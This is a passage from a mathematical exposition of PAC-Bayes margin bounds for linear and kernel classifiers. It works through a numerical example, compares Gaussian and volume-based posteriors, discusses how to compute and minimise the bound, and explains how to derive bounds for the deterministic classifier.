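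The result is a softened error count, in which an example on the boundary counts as half an error, one far on the right side as almost zero, and one far on the wrong side as almost one. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) calls this curve the probit loss. As $\mu$ grows, each term approaches 0 or 1 and the average approaches the empirical risk of the deterministic classifier $w$.

In *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors* (2018), Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues do the same calculation for noise with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The only change is that $\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma x}$ replaces $\|x\|$ as the standard deviation of the noise in the score.

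### The bound and a worked example

Putting both results into the theorem gives Langford's PAC-Bayes margin bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, for all weight vectors $w$ and all $\mu > 0$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q_{w,\mu})\,\big\|\,R(Q_{w,\mu})\big) \leq \frac{\frac{\mu^2}{2} + \ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}}{m}.$$

Suppose a linear classifier is trained on 1000 examples, of which 900 have normalised margin 0.3, 80 have 0.1 and 20 have $-0.1$. The deterministic classifier misclassifies the 20 with negative margin, so its empirical risk is 0.02. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on the Gibbs classifier depends on $\mu$ as follows.

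| Scale $\mu$ | Empirical Gibbs risk | KL divergence | Upper bound on the true Gibbs risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.570 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 2 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 0.144 | 8 | 0.219 |
| 6 | 0.069 | 18 | 0.144 |
| 8 | 0.040 | 32 | 0.123 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 50 | 0.129 |
| 15 | 0.024 | 112.5 | 0.181 |

At $\mu = 0$ the posterior equals the prior, and the Gibbs classifier predicts each label with probability 1/2. A small $\mu$ adds little KL divergence but leaves the predictions noisy. A large $\mu$ makes them almost deterministic, but beyond about 8 the extra KL divergence raises the bound more than the lower risk reduces it. The bound is lowest near $\mu = 8.3$, where it is still 0.123 to three digits.

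At $\mu = 8$ the empirical Gibbs risk is 0.040. The 900 comfortable examples contribute 0.007 of this, the 20 misclassified ones contribute 0.016, and the 80 examples with margin 0.1 contribute 0.017, although the deterministic classifier gets all 80 right. So two classifiers with the same number of training errors can have quite different bounds.

We can validly pick the best row of this table after seeing all the rows, because each pair $(w, \mu)$ defines one posterior and the theorem holds for all posteriors at once. Langford also notes that this is valid. For the same reason, the weight vector can come from a support vector machine, logistic regression or a guess.

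The 0.123 is an upper bound on the error of the Gibbs classifier. The deterministic classifier errs at most twice as often, so its upper bound is 0.246.

### Why the number of weights drops out

The calculation does not depend on the number of weights. Under the Occam's razor bound, storing a thousand 32-bit weights gives a complexity term of about 22,000 nats, compared with 32 nats for the Gaussian posterior in the example.

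With a thousand weights and $\mu = 9$, the noise vector has length about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ and the centre has length 9, so a typical draw makes an angle of about 74 degrees with $w$. It still classifies an example with margin 0.3 correctly with probability 0.997. In a space with many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any one example, so even a long noise vector barely changes that example's score. The posterior can therefore spread over a large region of classifiers, many of them far from $w$, that still get most of the examples right.

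The bound can still depend on the dimension through the margins. Adding features that $w$ ignores leaves $w \cdot x$ unchanged and makes $x$ longer. If such features double the length of every example, they halve every margin in the running example. Then $\mu = 16$ gives the same empirical Gibbs risk of 0.040, but the KL divergence is 128, and a bound of 0.123 takes about 3300 examples instead of 1000. Small margins loosen the bound for any method of this kind. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) proves a margin bound that matches a known lower limit up to a constant factor, and both grow as the margin shrinks.

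### Direction, variance and the position of the origin

Fixing the variance at 1 loses no generality. If we instead leave $w$ at its own length and give both prior and posterior variance $\sigma^2$, the KL divergence becomes $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and the Gibbs risk depends on $\|w\|/\sigma$ in the same way that it depended on $\mu$. Rivasplata and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent. For example, a weight vector of length 4 with noise of standard deviation 0.5 corresponds to $\mu = 8$.

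Choosing $\sigma$ after seeing the data does not make the prior over classifiers depend on the data, because a linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weight vector, so $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ is the same distribution over classifiers for every $\sigma$. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, recommends thinking of the prior as the uniform distribution over directions and of the posterior as a non-uniform one.

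The same construction works for more than two classes. In *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026), the weights form a matrix with one row per class, and the KL divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by $2\sigma^2$.

The position of the origin, however, matters a great deal. For example, the sum classifier for the students predicts a pass when five marks out of 100 add up to more than 250. With a constant 1 appended to the marks, its weights are $(1,1,1,1,1,-250)$, and a student who has 60 on every assignment and passes has a normalised margin of 0.0015. At $\mu = 8$ the Gibbs classifier is barely better than random guessing on this student, with an error probability of 0.495. Subtracting 50 from every mark before appending the constant changes the weights to $(1,1,1,1,1,0)$ and leaves every prediction the same, but raises the student's margin to 0.999.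 The error probability at $\mu = 8$ is then below one in a trillion.

The two bounds differ so much because the prior differs. In the first set of coordinates, a random weight vector hardly ever puts the threshold near 250, so the prior gives very little probability to classifiers like the sum classifier. A teacher who knows beforehand that the pass mark is 50 can build this into the prior by centring the marks. If the teacher tried several shifts and reported the lowest bound, the guarantee would no longer hold unless they divided $\delta$ among the shifts.

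Some support vector machine software learns a separate offset $b$ and predicts $\operatorname{sign}(w \cdot x + b)$, a form that Langford leaves out. Appending a constant feature to $x$ makes the derivation apply, but $b$ then adds to the length of $w$.

### Kernels

A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained to have large margins, and it often works in a feature space with far more dimensions than the input. A function $\Phi$ maps each input into that space, and a kernel $k(x, x')$ computes the dot product $\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')$ directly, without ever writing out $\Phi(x)$. Training returns a coefficient $\alpha_i$ for each example, and the weight vector is $w = \sum_i \alpha_i \Phi(x_i)$. The bound needs only three dot products, and the kernel supplies them all:

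$$w\cdot\Phi(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x_i,x), \qquad \|\Phi(x)\|^2 = k(x,x), \qquad \|w\|^2 = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j).$$

The normalised margin is therefore

$$\gamma(x,y) = \frac{y\sum_i \alpha_i k(x_i,x)}{\sqrt{k(x,x)\,\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)}},$$

and the rest of the calculation stays as it was. (The formula in Langford's tutorial omits the label $y$, without which misclassified examples could get positive margins.)

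The Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x') = \exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2s^2)$ with a width $s$ set by the user, has an infinite-dimensional feature space. Any bound that grows with the number of weights is vacuous there, but the margin bound keeps the same form.

When the feature space has infinitely many dimensions, the posterior's draws lie outside it, because a vector with infinitely many independent standard normal coordinates has infinite length with probability 1. Rivasplata and colleagues work through this problem. But the Gibbs classifier needs only the dot product of the noise with $\Phi(x)$, an infinite sum that converges with probability 1 to a normal variable with variance $k(x,x)$ because $\Phi(x)$ has finite length.

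So nobody has to draw a weight vector. Because the Gibbs classifier makes a fresh draw for every prediction, it is the same thing as adding noise to the score:

$$\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\|w\|}\sum_i\alpha_i k(x_i,x) + \xi\sqrt{k(x,x)}\right), \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

### The 2002 version

Langford and Shawe-Taylor used a different posterior, which equals the prior in every direction perpendicular to $w$. Along $w$ it is the standard normal distribution restricted to values above $\mu$ and rescaled to integrate to 1. Because this posterior is the prior restricted to a region of prior probability $\bar F(\mu)$, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/\bar F(\mu))$. At $\mu = 8$ that is 35.0 nats, compared with 32 for the shifted Gaussian.

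The paper contains a small error, which Langford corrected in the tutorial. One step that fails is the bound on the empirical Gibbs risk, where the proof replaces the component of the drawn vector along $w$ by its smallest possible value, $\mu$. This gives a valid bound for an example that $w$ classifies correctly, because a larger component makes an error less likely. For a misclassified example, a larger component makes an error more likely, so the formula underestimates the probability of error. The difference is tiny in practice. For an example with margin $-0.1$ and $\mu = 8$, the formula gives 0.789 and the true probability is about 0.793. With the shifted Gaussian, the formula is exact for every example.

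The 2002 paper also states a simpler theorem for a single margin threshold $\gamma$. It counts every training example below the threshold as a full error, then adds a small allowance for the noise and a term for the KL divergence. The KL divergence is roughly $9/(2\gamma^2)$, because keeping the noise from flipping an example at the threshold takes $\mu \approx 3/\gamma$. This version is easier to interpret, but it ignores each example's exact margin. In the running example, a threshold of 0.3 turns 100 of the 1000 examples into errors, and the bound on the Gibbs classifier is about 0.22 at best, compared with 0.123 when each example is evaluated at its own margin.

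### Measuring volume instead

Two years earlier, Herbrich and Graepel had derived a margin bound geometrically in *A PAC-Bayesian Margin Bound for Linear Classifiers*. Their prior is uniform over weight vectors of length 1, which gives the same distribution over classifiers as the standard Gaussian, but their posterior is different.

Suppose $w$ classifies all $m$ training examples correctly and the smallest normalised margin is $\Gamma$. Rotating $w$ by any angle smaller than $\arcsin\Gamma$ can't push an example across the boundary, so all the weight vectors within that angle also make no training errors. These vectors form a cap on the unit sphere. The posterior is uniform over the cap, its empirical Gibbs risk is zero, and the KL divergence is the logarithm of one over the cap's share of the sphere. The resulting bound on the deterministic classifier, with the factor of 2 included, is

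$$R(w) \leq \frac2m\left(d\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{1-\Gamma^2}} + 2\ln m + \ln\frac1\delta + 2\right), \qquad d = \min(m,n),$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the feature space.

The bound again depends on the number of dimensions, because a cap of fixed angle takes up a share of the sphere that shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. For a fair comparison with the Gaussian bound, suppose $\delta = 0.05$ and all 1000 examples have margin 0.3. The best $\mu$ is then about 9, and the Gaussian bound is 0.062 for the Gibbs classifier and 0.124 for the deterministic one.

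| Dimensions | Volume bound | Gaussian bound, doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.124 |
| 100 | 0.653 | 0.124 |
| 1000 | above 1 | 0.124 |

The volume bound is better up to about 14 dimensions and vacuous from about 160. With a Gaussian kernel, $d$ equals $m$, so the bound exceeds 1 unless the smallest margin is above about 0.92. Langford and Shawe-Taylor say the paper comes close to their own approach, but they also object that it doesn't scale to high-dimensional feature spaces.

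The cap is a poor choice when there are many dimensions because every classifier in it must classify every training example correctly. With a margin of 0.3, this allows rotations of only 17.5 degrees, while the typical Gaussian draw above was 74 degrees away from $w$. The Gaussian posterior can include such distant classifiers because it allows a small probability of error on each example. It can therefore also handle training errors, whereas the volume bound assumes a noise-free source and a classifier that makes no training errors.

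### Examples of equal length

Both bounds use the normalised margin, which divides by the length of the example, whereas a support vector machine uses $y\,w\cdot x/\|w\|$, without that division. The support vector machine's training objective adds the squared length of $w$ to a penalty on examples with small $y\,w\cdot x$. McAllester remarks that the PAC-Bayes bound is very similar to this objective, with a smooth Gaussian curve in place of the usual penalty. But the curve is applied to $y\,w\cdot x/\|x\|$, so the bound and the objective treat the same examples as difficult only if all the examples have the same length.

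When examples differ in length, the machine's measure of safety, distance from the boundary, can be very misleading. An example of length 10 with normalised margin 0.05 and one of length 1 with normalised margin 0.5 both lie at distance 0.5 from the boundary, so they count as equally safe. At $\mu = 8$, however, the Gibbs classifier errs on the first with probability 0.34 and on the second with probability 0.00003.

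Herbrich and Graepel conclude that one should always normalise the data in feature space before training a support vector machine. They tested this on two small datasets, thyroid (140 training examples, 5 features) and sonar (124 training examples, 60 features), using polynomial kernels of increasing degree and 100 random splits. Normalising lowered the test error in almost all cases, by a statistically significant amount. Two small datasets are weak evidence for "always", but the geometric reason for the advice is sound. For a classifier without an offset, the length of an example doesn't affect the prediction, so there is little reason to let it affect the training.

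Langford's bound is valid for examples of any length because the formula divides each example by its length. Normalising the examples beforehand therefore leaves the bound for a given $w$ unchanged, but it affects which $w$ the machine learns. That $w$ will tend to have larger normalised margins and so a lower bound.

With a kernel, normalising means replacing $k(x,x')$ by $k(x,x')/\sqrt{k(x,x)\,k(x',x')}$. The Gaussian kernel needs no such step, since $k(x,x) = 1$ for every input. Weighted votes among $n$ voters who each answer $+1$ or $-1$ don't need it either, since the vector of answers always has length $\sqrt n$. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) applies the same Gaussian formula to such votes.

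## Computing and minimising the bound

Evaluating the bound takes little work for a trained linear classifier, whatever the training method. It takes more work when the posterior is not a Gaussian with unit variance or when the bound itself is the training objective.

### Evaluating the bound on a trained classifier

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the normalised margin $\gamma_i$ of each of the $m$ training examples.
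2. For a trial scale $\mu$, compute the empirical Gibbs risk $q = \frac1m\sum_i \bar F(\mu\gamma_i)$ and the right-hand side $b = \big(\frac{\mu^2}{2} + \ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}\big)/m$.
3. Find the largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) \leq b$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other scales and keep the smallest $p$.

For step 3, *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) uses bisection. The answer lies between $q$ and 1, so we repeatedly try the midpoint and discard the half that cannot contain the answer. In the running example at $\mu = 8$, with $q = 0.040$ and $b = 0.0419$, the first trial is 0.52. The binary kl there is 0.563, which exceeds $b$, so the answer lies below 0.52. The next trials are 0.28, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.13, which place the answer between 0.10 and 0.13. Twenty halvings reduce the interval to less than a millionth.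 The upper end of the last interval is the safest value to report, because the last trial point may lie slightly below the answer.

For step 4, Langford suggests a binary search over scales from 1 to 100. The bound could have several local minima in $\mu$, but Langford found only one for support vector machines on reasonable datasets. If the search stops at a minimum other than the lowest, the bound is still valid but looser than necessary.

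Computing the margins takes almost all the time needed to evaluate the bound. For a kernel classifier with $s$ support vectors (the training examples with non-zero coefficients), computing the length of $w$ takes about $s^2$ kernel evaluations, and Langford gives the computing time as quadratic in $s$. Scoring all $m$ training examples takes $ms$ evaluations, which is more than $s^2$ if only a few examples are support vectors. Training the classifier usually takes longer than either step.

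A separately learned offset $b_0$ can loosen the bound. It adds to the length of the weight vector once we append the constant feature, but the usual support vector machine objective does not penalise it. Suppose $w$ has length 4, $b_0$ is 3 and every example has length 1. An example with score 1.2 is at distance 0.3 from the boundary. After we append the constant, the weight vector has length 5 and the example has length $\sqrt2$, so the normalised margin is only 0.17. Appending the constant before training is therefore better when we plan to compute the bound, because the objective then penalises the offset too.

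### Posteriors with other covariances

The posterior so far has had the same variance as the prior in every direction. A general Gaussian $\mathcal N(w, \Sigma)$ has the KL divergence

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\big(\|w\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma - n - \ln\det\Sigma\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of weights. Halving the standard deviation of the noise on one weight adds 0.32 nats. If the running example has ten weights, halving the noise on all of them adds 3.2 nats, and $\mu$ can then fall from 8 to 4 without changing the Gibbs risk. The total KL divergence drops from 32 to 11.2 and the bound from 0.123 to 0.094. With a thousand weights the same change would add 318 nats, so unit variance is much better there.

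A full covariance matrix can reduce the noise in just the directions that matter, but it has $n(n+1)/2$ free entries, or 1830 for 60 weights. Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015), in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*, fitted posteriors with full covariance matrices to seven small datasets. The objective is not convex, and they warn that the many parameters may give it more local optima. They recommend a reparametrisation whose size grows with the number of examples instead of with $n^2$. A full matrix helped on some datasets. On one breast cancer dataset the test error was 1.1 per cent with a full covariance matrix and 35.1 per cent with a separate variance for each weight, possibly because the simpler fit had stopped at a poor local optimum.

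### When the Gibbs risk needs simulation

The Gaussian posterior gives the empirical Gibbs risk of a linear classifier exactly. For other posteriors, or for neural networks, there is usually no formula. The standard remedy is to draw $N$ classifiers independently from $Q$ and average their empirical risks, which gives an estimate $\bar R_N$. This estimate may be too low by chance, so it needs an upper limit of its own, with its own confidence parameter $\delta'$. Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, state it as

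$$\hat R(Q) \leq \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\bar R_N,\; \frac1N\ln\frac{2}{\delta'}\right),$$

which holds with probability at least $1-\delta'$ over the draws. Since $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}$ increases with its first argument, *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) points out that we can put an upper limit on the empirical risk in its place. The result is a nested formula, which *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) uses for Gaussian posteriors:

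$$R(Q) \leq \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\Big(\bar R_N,\, \tfrac1N\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta'}\Big),\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}}{m}\right).$$

The bound fails with probability at most $\delta + \delta'$. To see how simulation affects the bound, suppose we had simulated the running example at $\mu = 8$ with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\delta' = 0.01$, and the average had been 0.040.

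| Draws $N$ | Upper limit on the empirical Gibbs risk | Bound on the true Gibbs risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.137 | 0.255 |
| 1000 | 0.063 | 0.158 |
| 10,000 | 0.047 | 0.133 |
| Exact formula | 0.040 | 0.123 |

More draws take only computing time, while a smaller $b$ needs more data. But it is easy to use too few draws. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025), which computes bounds for merged neural networks, originally used ten and reports that the variance between them was small. It describes a simpler correction, Hoeffding's inequality, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta')/2N}$. At $\delta' = 0.01$, this adds 0.48 with ten draws and 0.048 with the thousand used in the paper's later check.

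### The Boltzmann posterior

Gaussian posteriors are a convenience. For a fixed $C$, the posterior that minimises Catoni's bound over all distributions is the Boltzmann distribution

$$Q^*(c) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(c)\,e^{-C m \hat R(c)}, \qquad Z = \mathbb E_{c\sim P}\, e^{-Cm\hat R(c)}.$$

The Boltzmann distribution multiplies the prior weight of each classifier by $e^{-C}$ for every training error. In the teacher's problem, the last-mark classifier makes 18 more errors than the sum classifier, so its weight is multiplied by $e^{-18C}$ relative to the sum classifier's. The teacher's posterior of $(0.9, 0.1)$ is the Boltzmann distribution for $C = 0.12$, while $C = 1$ would give the last-mark classifier a weight of about one in 66 million.

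This is arithmetic for two classifiers, but for weight vectors $Z$ is an integral over the whole space with no known formula. Estimating it by averaging over draws from the prior doesn't work because good classifiers are too rare among them. A posterior 32 nats from the prior, for example, covers roughly $10^{-14}$ of the prior's mass.

The usual approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of weight vectors that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its probability under $Q^*$. The required length of the run (the mixing time) is generally unknown, so Germain and colleagues conclude that there is no real control over the precision of the result, and they use Gaussians instead. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) studies a walk that moves down the gradient of the loss with added noise. One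 of its bounds for the Boltzmann posterior carries over to the walk only if the KL divergence between the walk's distribution and the posterior is exponentially small in the sample size, which enough computation can achieve.

Ujváry and colleagues estimated how much restricting the posterior to Gaussians loosens the bound for small neural networks. Their sampler needs gradients, so they replaced the error count with a bounded smooth loss when drawing from the posterior. They estimated the KL divergence by thermodynamic integration, which runs separate chains at several strengths between the prior and the full posterior and adds up the average losses. On 60,000 handwritten digits labelled odd or even, the estimated bound was 0.108, compared with 0.164 for a Gaussian with independent weights. The 0.108 is not a proven bound, because the formula for simulation error requires independent draws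 and successive steps of a chain are not independent. Ujváry and colleagues rely instead on assumptions that they acknowledge cannot be completely verified.

The loss from using a Gaussian approximation may be smaller for linear classifiers. Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin prove that the best Gaussian approximation approaches the lowest possible risk at the same rate as the Boltzmann posterior, provided that classifiers with nearly the same direction rarely disagree. However, the risks of the two can still differ at any given sample size, and the result assumes that the optimiser finds the best Gaussian.

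### Training by minimising the bound

Since the theorem holds for all posteriors at once, we can search for the weight vector with the lowest bound. Germain and colleagues wrote down two objectives for this. Because the variance is fixed at one, the length of $w$ now plays the role of $\mu$. The kl objective is the bound from the first part of this section, with their exact constant $\xi(m)$:

$$B(w) = \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \bar F\!\Big(\frac{y_i\,w\cdot x_i}{\|x_i\|}\Big),\; \frac{\frac12\|w\|^2+\ln\frac{\xi(m)}{\delta}}{m}\right).$$

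The Catoni objective leaves out everything that does not affect the location of the minimum for a fixed $C$:

$$C\sum_{i=1}^m \bar F\!\Big(\frac{y_i\,w\cdot x_i}{\|x_i\|}\Big) + \tfrac12\|w\|^2.$$

The soft-margin support vector machine minimises

$$C\sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(0,\,1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i\big) + \tfrac12\|w\|^2.$$

If all examples have length 1, the Catoni objective differs from the support vector machine's objective only in its penalty per example. It uses the Gaussian tail, which is not convex, instead of the convex hinge loss.

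| Score $y\,w\cdot x$ | Hinge loss | Gaussian tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $-5$ | 6 | 1.000 |
| $-1$ | 2 | 0.841 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.001 |

Germain and colleagues call the hinge loss a convex relaxation of the Gaussian tail, although it lies below the tail for scores above about 0.8. In practice, the two differ most on badly misclassified examples, at the top of the table. Under the hinge loss, a mislabelled example far on the wrong side can move the boundary a long way. Under the Gaussian tail, the loss on that example is never more than 1, as in an error count. But the tail is also nearly flat there, so badly misclassified examples have almost no effect on gradient descent, which can settle in a local minimum. The support vector machine's objective has a single minimum, but it may not give the fewest errors.

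For the Catoni objective, Germain and colleagues ran gradient descent from 10 random starting points when $C$ was at most 10 and from 100 when it was larger. The kl objective is also non-convex, but it tended to have only one local minimum, so they ran gradient descent on it once.

The gradients show how the two objectives are related. Up to a positive factor, the gradient of the kl objective equals that of the Catoni objective with

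$$C = \ln\frac{1-\hat R}{\hat R} - \ln\frac{1-B}{B},$$

where $\hat R$ is the current empirical Gibbs risk and $B$ the current bound. So minimising the kl objective adjusts $C$ automatically during training. In the running example, $\hat R = 0.040$ and $B = 0.123$ give $C \approx 1.2$, close to the value of 1 that gave the lowest Catoni bound in the earlier table.

Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin instead put the hinge loss inside the PAC-Bayes objective. The average hinge loss under a Gaussian has a closed form, and the objective becomes convex. Average test error on their seven datasets fell slightly, but the error did not fall on every dataset. On a DNA dataset it was 4.2 per cent, against 23.6 per cent with the error count and a full covariance matrix, while on a heart-scan dataset it was 19.2 per cent against 6.9 per cent.

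### Whether the lowest bound gives the best classifier

Langford argued in 2005 that choosing the classifier with the lower bound gives a better guarantee but not necessarily a lower true error, and that in many situations another criterion, such as the training error, works better. Training on the bound may therefore lower the bound without lowering the true error. Centring the students' marks, for instance, changed the bound enormously without changing any predictions.

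Germain and colleagues also found that minimising the kl objective gave a smaller bound than choosing $C$ by cross-validation on 18 of 19 datasets with simple threshold features. But cross-validation gave the lower test error on 16, though the difference was statistically significant on only three. (Cross-validation trains on part of the data, measures the error on the rest, and rotates the parts.) *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound* (2016) reports that most papers in the field replace the bound with a weighted sum of empirical risk and KL divergence and tune the weight by cross-validation. It reports no known case where a bound was tight enough to compete with cross-validation for this purpose.

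*Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* (2022) reports a more favourable comparison. On 10 datasets, averaged over 20 random splits, support vector machines whose parameters were chosen by a PAC-Bayes bound had about the same error as cross-validated ones, and choosing by the bound took one training run per parameter value instead of ten. These results are compatible with Langford's point, because even a loose bound can choose among a few settings if it ranks them roughly correctly, whereas a search over all weight vectors will favour those that lower the bound without lowering the true error.

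Label noise makes the weight on the KL divergence matter more. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study the rule that minimises

$$m\,H\big(\hat R(Q)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P),$$

where $H$ is the binary entropy and both terms are in bits. With $\beta = 1$ the solution is a Bayesian posterior for a model in which noise flips each label with the same unknown probability. They prove that this choice can overfit however large the sample. If some posterior close to the prior has a true risk of 0.1, the rule's true risk can converge to $1 - 2^{-H(0.1)} = 0.28$. The sources that achieve this are artificial, with a long list of classifiers that each copy one bit of the input. Any fixed $\beta$ has the same defect to some degree. The excess risk vanishes if $\beta$ grows with the sample, ideally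 about as fast as $\sqrt m$, but not if it grows faster than $m$.

This rule does not minimise a valid bound, and Zhu and colleagues leave its relation to the standard linear objective open. Its solution is a Boltzmann distribution with $C = \frac1\beta\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{\hat R}$, so it can be compared with the kl objective. At an empirical risk of 0.1, $\beta = 1$ gives $C = 2.2$ for every sample size. At the same risk and a KL divergence of 32, the kl objective gives $C = 0.86$ with 1000 examples and $C = 0.10$ with 100,000, shrinking roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, the rate that Zhu and colleagues recommend. Their result is therefore a warning against carrying a fixed $C$ from a small sample to a large one, and does not count against minimising the kl bound. Catoni's own guarantee has the same weakness when $C$ is fixed. With $C = 1$ and a best achievable risk of 0.1, the bound on the minimiser's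 risk levels off at 0.15 as the sample grows.

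## From the randomised classifier to the one in use

The bound of 0.123 in the running example applies to the Gibbs classifier, which draws a new weight vector for every prediction. Few people deploy such a classifier, because two patients with identical test results should get the same diagnosis. Most use the deterministic classifier, whose weight vector $w$ is the centre of the posterior. The simplest way to get a bound for this classifier is to double the Gibbs bound. Other methods can give tighter bounds, but each has additional requirements.

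### The deterministic classifier as a majority vote

The majority vote of a posterior gives each input the label predicted by classifiers with more than half of the posterior probability. For the Gaussian posterior $\mathcal N(\mu u, I)$, this is always the label that $w$ predicts.

To prove it, take any draw $v$ and reflect it through the centre to get $v' = 2\mu u - v$. The posterior is symmetric about its centre, so $v$ and $v'$ are equally likely. Their scores on an input $x$ satisfy

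$$v\cdot x + v'\cdot x = 2\mu\, u\cdot x.$$

If $u\cdot x$ is positive, at least one of the two scores is positive, so at least half of the posterior's weight agrees with $w$. The share is strictly more than half because both members of the pair agree with $w$ when the draw is close enough to the centre, and such draws have positive probability. The same argument holds for negative $u\cdot x$ with the signs reversed.

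The proof uses only the Gaussian's symmetry and its positive probability near the centre, so it also covers Gaussians with other covariance matrices. In *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, Langford and Shawe-Taylor used a posterior that was not symmetric along $w$, so they needed a different pairing, which reversed only the part of the draw perpendicular to $w$.

### The factor of two

Whenever $w$ misclassifies an example, at least half of the posterior's weight misclassifies it too, so the Gibbs classifier errs there with probability at least one half. Averaging over the source gives $R(Q) \geq \frac12 R(w)$, or

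$$R(w) \leq 2R(Q).$$

Langford and Shawe-Taylor call this a folk theorem. It holds for every source and uses up none of $\delta$.

In the running example, the upper bound on the deterministic classifier's error is therefore 0.246, although that classifier gets only 2 per cent of the training examples wrong. The doubling applies to the whole bound, including the part that comes from the KL divergence and the finite sample. More data would shrink that part but not the factor of two. If the sample kept growing with the same distribution of margins, the doubled bound would approach 0.04, twice the error rate of $w$.

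Whether the factor of two is accurate depends on the margins of the examples near the boundary and of those that $w$ gets wrong. Suppose that 90 per cent of the examples from a source have normalised margin 0.9 and the other 10 per cent all have one other margin. At $\mu = 8$:

| Margin of the other 10 per cent | True risk of $w$ | Gibbs risk | Twice the Gibbs risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $-0.01$ | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.106 |
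| $-0.9$ | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| $0.01$ | 0 | 0.047 | 0.094 |

In the first row, $w$ is narrowly wrong on the difficult examples, while the Gibbs classifier gets almost half of them right by chance, so the factor of two is nearly exact. In the second row, $w$ is wrong by such a wide margin that almost every draw makes the same errors, and the two classifiers have the same risk. In the third row, $w$ makes no errors, but the Gibbs classifier makes some.

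Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, express the relation exactly. Let $g_1$ be the Gibbs classifier's error rate on the examples that $w$ gets wrong, and $g_0$ its error rate on those that $w$ gets right. Then $R(Q) = g_1R(w) + g_0(1-R(w))$, and so

$$R(w) = \frac{R(Q)-g_0}{g_1-g_0}.$$

The factor of two is the worst case, with $g_1 = \frac12$ and $g_0 = 0$. On the training sample of the running example, $g_1$ is 0.788 and $g_0$ is 0.025. We cannot put these values directly into the formula, because we chose $w$ using the same sample.

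Leblanc and Germain get a guaranteed minimum for $g_1$ when each feature is the answer, $+1$ or $-1$, of one voter in a fixed list, because the score then cannot be arbitrarily close to zero. With three voters of weights 5, 3 and 1, the most even split is 5 against 4, so the absolute value of the score is at least 1. Whenever the vote is wrong, the Gibbs classifier is then wrong with probability at least 0.718, and the factor drops from 2 to $1/0.718 \approx 1.39$. With hundreds of voters, an almost even split usually exists, and the factor is again close to 2.

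To avoid this, they set small weights to zero and increase the large ones after training. On 12 datasets their bounds were at least as good as those of all the rival methods, but their classifiers sometimes had higher test error. On the MNIST handwritten digits, their bound was 23.6 per cent and their test error 22.6 per cent, compared with 26.9 per cent and 8.0 per cent for the factor-two method. Their method gains essentially nothing for real-valued features, since an example can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary.

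### Asking for a margin

Langford and Shawe-Taylor also proposed replacing the factor of two with a small added error. The Gibbs classifier correctly classifies an example that $w$ misclassifies when the noise pushes the score just over the boundary. This becomes rare if we require the drawn classifier to clear the boundary by some distance.

The idea works as follows for the shifted Gaussian. Fix a number $t \geq 0$ before seeing the data, and charge a drawn vector $v$ with a failure whenever

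$$\frac{y\,v\cdot x}{\|x\|} \leq t.$$

A failure is a loss of 0 or 1, so the PAC-Bayes theorem applies to it with the same KL divergence, for all $w$ and $\mu$ at once. The score on the left is normal with mean $\mu\gamma$ and variance 1, so the average number of failures on the training sample is

$$\hat R_t(Q) = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \bar F(\mu\gamma_i - t).$$

If $w$ misclassifies an example, the mean of the score is zero or negative, and the score exceeds $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon = \bar F(t)$. The draw therefore fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Averaging over the source gives

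$$R(w) \leq \frac{R_t(Q)}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad R(w) \leq R_t(Q) + \varepsilon.$$

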